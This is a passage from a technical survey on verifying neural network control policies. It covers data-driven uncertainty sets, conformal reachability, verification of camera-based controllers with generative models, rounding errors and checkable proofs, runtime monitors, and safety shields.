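In *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees*, Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026) fit models to all three standards. They keep the engineer's equations and adjust only how much certain quantities may vary. For a pendulum, these are the initial angle, the initial velocity, the torque, a disturbance on the angle and the measurement noise. A linear program finds the five ranges that make the reachable sets as small as possible while still letting the model reproduce every recorded run. The simulated "real" pendulum was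 5% longer than the one in the model, and the fitted ranges had to account for the difference.

The linear program uses linearized equations. To make the result hold for the original nonlinear model, the method adds the linearization error to the permitted disturbances. Without this correction, a simulation-conformant model of a planar quadrotor could reproduce about 90% of unseen runs under small disturbances and 70% under large ones.

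The most useful result for verifying policies is that the trace-conformant models had almost the same set sizes as the reachset-conformant models, even though the reachset-conformant models reproduced none of the unseen runs as complete sequences. Simulation conformance required larger sets, which were 1.67 times as large per output dimension on the quadrotor.

The method also bounds the probability that the model can reproduce a new run. Suppose there are n recorded runs and d adjustable ranges. At most d of the runs determine the solution of the linear program, and removing any other run would change nothing. A new run drawn from the same source is no more likely than the others to be one of these special runs, so on average the model covers it with probability at least

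1 − d/(n + 1)

For the pendulum with 500 runs, this probability is 99%. A stronger version of the guarantee covers a new run with probability at least 95%, unless the recorded data were too unrepresentative. The chance of that is less than one in a million. Raising the 95% to 98% would take about 1,160 runs.

If the verifier proves every run of such a model safe, the next real run is safe with probability at least 95%, provided it comes from the same distribution as the data. This guarantee lasts only as long as the recorded runs, which was ten steps of 0.05 seconds for the pendulum. Lützow and colleagues also used recordings from a KUKA industrial robot, and a trace-conformant model covered 98% of unseen cases. All cases were short windows cut at random from the same 34 recorded motions, so the result is weak evidence of how the model would perform on a new kind of motion.

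### A learned model under a new policy

A new policy may take the system into states that the recorded data hardly cover. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees*, studied how well reachable sets computed from data survive such a change. Their method has four steps:

1. Fit a linear model to 100 training runs by least squares.
2. For each of 100 further runs, start the model in the recorded initial state and apply the recorded actions. Note the largest error during the run, measured in standard deviations.
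3. Take the second-largest of these 100 values as a threshold.
4. Push the initial set and all permitted actions through the model, and widen each resulting set by the threshold.

With 95% confidence, a new run collected in the same way has at least a 95% chance of staying inside the sets at every step. This holds even if the noise is unbounded. For a linear system with five state variables, the table shows the percentage of new runs that stayed inside the sets over five steps. The two comparison methods measure how far the states themselves lie from a predicted set or from the average run.

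| New runs | Prediction error | Distance from predicted set | Distance from average run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same conditions as the data | 100.00 | 98.2 | 97.7 |
| Starts only at corners of the initial set | 99.98 | 62.1 | 73.8 |
| New feedback controller | 100.00 | 97.0 | 83.0 |
| Corner starts and extreme constant actions | 100.00 | 66.7 | 11.3 |

The prediction-error method does better because much of its error does not depend on the policy. In the running example, a model with the right equation is off by w₀ + w₁ + … + wₖ₋₁ after k steps, whatever the policy does. If the model instead uses 0.98u where the true equation has u, this adds an error of 0.02 times the sum of the actions, which depends on the policy and could be much larger under a new one.

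Guaranteeing coverage for a new policy therefore requires a bound ρ on the part of the error caused by the wrong model, and this bound must hold for every permitted start and action. Increasing the threshold by 2ρ then restores the guarantee. Huang and colleagues leave estimating ρ from data to future work, so the last three rows of the table are experimental results without a guarantee. The argument also requires a linear system, where the effects of noise and model error add up separately.

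The sets are also too coarse for many safety proofs. After five steps, they had about six times the volume of those from the comparison methods, and they allow every permitted action in every state. In the running example, allowing any u from −0.5 to 0 brings back the false alarm at step two. The controllers in the tests were simple formulas, not neural networks. A policy analysis such as CROWN could restrict the actions in each state, but the verifier would then have to add the model's error to the predicted states before passing them to the policy.

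### When the policy sees through a camera

A formula can describe what a cruise control policy observes, but not what a camera records, because the image depends on the vehicle's position and also on lighting, weather and everything else in view. If a verifier let each of the 216,000 numbers in a 200 by 360 pixel colour image vary within a range, most combinations would be noise that no camera would produce. The policy might choose any action on such an image, so the computed set of actions would be too large to be useful.

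*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021), by Katz and colleagues, replaces the camera with a network that generates images. The policy in their case study uses a camera on the wing to steer a taxiing aircraft along the centre of a runway. The generator is a generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns to produce images that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones. Its four inputs are the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading and two noise values that account for other differences between images. Connecting the generator to the policy gives a single network that maps these inputs to an action. The image becomes an intermediate layer of that network, so the methods for policies that observe the state directly also apply to this system.

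Katz and colleagues still had to reduce the images to 8 by 16 grey pixels and train a smaller network to imitate the GAN, which was too hard to analyze. The verified system therefore uses images from the smaller network, which only approximates the GAN. An aircraft using the policy would at least have to reduce its camera images in the same way.

*Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024), by Cai, Fan and Bak, reduces two sources of excess in the computed sets. *Composition* adds the dynamics to the combined network, so the analysis tracks which state goes with which action. *Unrolling* chains several control steps into one larger network and carries bounds across them, as described earlier. The paper applies this approach to the taxiing system and to the emergency braking system on which CLIPPER was later tested.

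A newer procedure has classified every region of the braking system as safe or unsafe, including those that CLIPPER left open. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, first simulate many runs from each region to look for failures. They then apply forward analysis, splitting, unrolling and backward analysis to the regions where they found none. A region counts as unsafe if it contains at least one failing start, so an unsafe region may also contain safe states. On a colour version of the braking system, which nobody had verified before, the procedure classified more than 80% of the state space.

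The colour version replaces the GAN with a *world model*, here a network that renders an image from the state and a few physical conditions such as lighting. A GAN's noise values have no clear physical meaning, so an engineer cannot tell which weather a proof for noise between −1 and 1 covers. With the world model, the proof covers a stated range of conditions, even if they change at every step, although they were fixed within each training run. The world model reproduced unseen frames more accurately than GANs with up to 130 times as many parameters.

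These guarantees do not cover images that the generator cannot produce. Suppose the policy in the running example estimates x from an image, and the error is at most 0.1 for every generated image. The system is then safe forever, as calculated earlier for an attacker with the same limit. But if the generator was trained without glare, the analysis will not reveal that a run can become unsafe in two steps when glare on the real lens raises the estimate by 2.5.

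Katz and colleagues measure how much of the range of real images their generator covers, using a metric called recall. Recall can reveal a poor generator, but it is an average over the collected images, which may not include conditions such as glare. A verifier could also allow a small change to every pixel of each generated image. This would cover slightly wrong images, but the verifier would again have to handle a separate input for every pixel. A failure found with a generator is easier to use than a proof, because engineers can recreate the situation with the real camera and check whether the policy fails there too.

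### Rounding errors and proofs that another program can check

Rounding can change the result when a run only just touches the unsafe set, as the worst run in the disturbed running example does at step ten. A program that starts at −1 and subtracts 0.1 ten times in double precision gets −2.000000000000001 and correctly reports a violation. Another program might add up the ten disturbances and check whether the total reaches 1. It would get 0.9999999999999999 and wrongly report that the system is safe. Rounding every partial sum upwards prevents this error.

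Kai Jia and Martin Rinard showed in 2020 that rounding errors can produce false certificates for trained networks. They searched for images that a verifier only just certified as safe from misclassification, and found misclassified inputs within the certified range. The verifier was complete in theory, but its implementation did not account for rounding.

The deployed policy is also not exactly the function that the verifier analyzed, because computers round the results of arithmetic. Two processors may add the same numbers in a different order and get slightly different actions. If engineers can bound this difference, they can treat it as another disturbance. Rounding can also make a safe run appear unsafe, so Akinwande and colleagues recompute apparently unsafe camera runs in higher-precision arithmetic.

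Careful rounding does not protect against programming mistakes in the verifier. A verifier can instead write out a proof for a separate, much smaller program to check. Take nine steps of the disturbed running example and consider the case where the ReLU is off throughout. The proof that no such run is unsafe consists of eleven inequalities:

- x₀ ≥ −1
- xₜ₊₁ ≥ xₜ − 1/10, for t from 0 to 8
- x₉ ≤ −2

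Adding the first ten inequalities gives x₉ ≥ −19/10, which contradicts the last one. A checker can confirm this exactly because it only has to add fractions, and the check doesn't depend on how the verifier found the inequalities. If the verifier splits the problem into cases, the proof needs a list of inequalities for every case, and the checker must also confirm that no case is missing. Omri Isac and colleagues added proofs of this kind to the network verifier Marabou in 2022. The checker can confirm that the constraints have no solution, but not that they describe the real system.

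Without a checkable proof, readers have to rely on the published verdict, and even that can be unclear. In the report on the 2026 closed-loop competition, Sasaki and colleagues give opposite results for immrax on attitude control. The results table marks the instance as falsified, but the text lists it as verified. The table fits their final discussion, which names attitude control as a case where immrax's continuous feedback can lead to a different outcome, while the plot fits the text because it shows a reachable set and no failing run. The benchmark description also gives the goal as showing that the specification does not hold, although the other three tools prove that it does. Anyone who needs the correct verdict should check the published code and result files.

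### Checking the assumptions while the system runs

A *runtime monitor* is a program that checks the assumptions of a proof during operation. In the running example, it can compute

wₜ = xₜ₊₁ − xₜ − uₜ

after every step and raise an alarm if the result lies outside [−0.1, 0.1]. It can also check that the run started in the initial set. If the measurements are exact and there has been no alarm, the run so far is one that the model permits, so the safety theorem covers it up to the proved horizon.

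The monitor gives no guarantee about the next disturbance. If w is suddenly −3, the alarm comes only after the state has become unsafe. A monitor is more useful when conditions change slowly. Suppose wear raises the largest disturbance to 0.12, and the first such disturbance occurs when the state is −1. The alarm comes at −1.12, and the state needs at least eight more steps to reach the unsafe set. Something still has to stop the system or switch to a backup controller within those steps.

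Measurement errors make the check inexact. If each reading of x may be off by 0.01, the computed w may be off by 0.02. An alarm threshold of 0.12 avoids false alarms but misses some violations, while a threshold of 0.08 catches every violation but sometimes raises a false alarm. For a camera policy, a monitor would have to search at every step to check whether the generator can produce an image close to the current one.

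The survey by Marzari and colleagues lists a runtime monitor that uses barrier functions to give probabilistic guarantees over several steps. A related study, *Verifying Online Safety Properties for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Marzari, Cicalese and colleagues, 2025), uses "online" for checks during training. It estimates the share of the state space where a policy's decisions violate a safety property, and uses that estimate to penalize the policy as it learns. An ordinary penalty often arrives only when the system enters an unsafe state, so it gives no information about nearby states.

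Exact verification would take too long to repeat throughout training, so the method samples states to estimate the size of the region where the policy violates its safety requirements, with a probabilistic guarantee on the estimate. The resulting policies entered fewer unsafe states in benchmarks and in navigation tasks with real robots. The guarantee does not cover whole runs after deployment, so a finished policy still needs multi-step verification or protection while it operates.

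### Overriding unsafe actions

A *shield* changes the policy's action before it reaches the environment. As shown earlier, the next state in the disturbed running example stays at or above −1 if u is at least −0.9 − x. The shield can therefore replace the policy's action u with

max(u, −0.9 − x)

At x = −1, the policy outputs 0 and the shield raises this to 0.1, which cancels the worst disturbance. Every run that starts at or above −1 now stays in that range, whatever the policy does. The safety proof depends only on the shield and the environment, so the policy can be a network of any size, and retraining it does not invalidate the proof.

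The shield depends on the same model as the earlier proofs. If the disturbance can reach −0.12, the state can fall below −1. The shield then pushes harder and returns the state to at least −1.02, so a slightly wrong bound does little harm in this example. The actuator must also be strong enough to cancel the worst disturbance. Finding states from which a safe action always exists is much harder when there are many variables, and Marzari and colleagues note that shields have mainly worked in small, discrete problems.

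When every action carries some risk, a shield can still limit the probability of failure. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) gives each run a risk budget, such as a 1% chance of ever reaching an unsafe state. The method first calculates the lowest failure probability that any choice of actions can achieve from each state. The shield then permits an action only if the remaining budget can cover the risk in the states that may follow.

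For example, suppose an action has a 10% chance of leading to a state where the risk is at least 5%, and otherwise leads to one where the risk can be zero. The action needs a budget of 0.1 × 5% = 0.5%, so the policy may take it with a budget of 1%. If the risk in the first state is at least 20% instead, the action needs a budget of 2%. The policy may then take it at most half the time, provided the alternative needs no budget.

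The budget may rise or fall during a run, but its average next value never exceeds its present value, so it is a supermartingale. Since the budget must be 1 in any unsafe state, the probability of failure is at most the starting budget. This bound holds during and after training. If the calculated minimum risks were too low, the shield would permit actions whose true minimum risk exceeds the budget. Standard value iteration approaches the risks from below, so Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use variants that give upper bounds. Their shield requires finitely many states and actions, and known probabilities for the transitions that affect safety.
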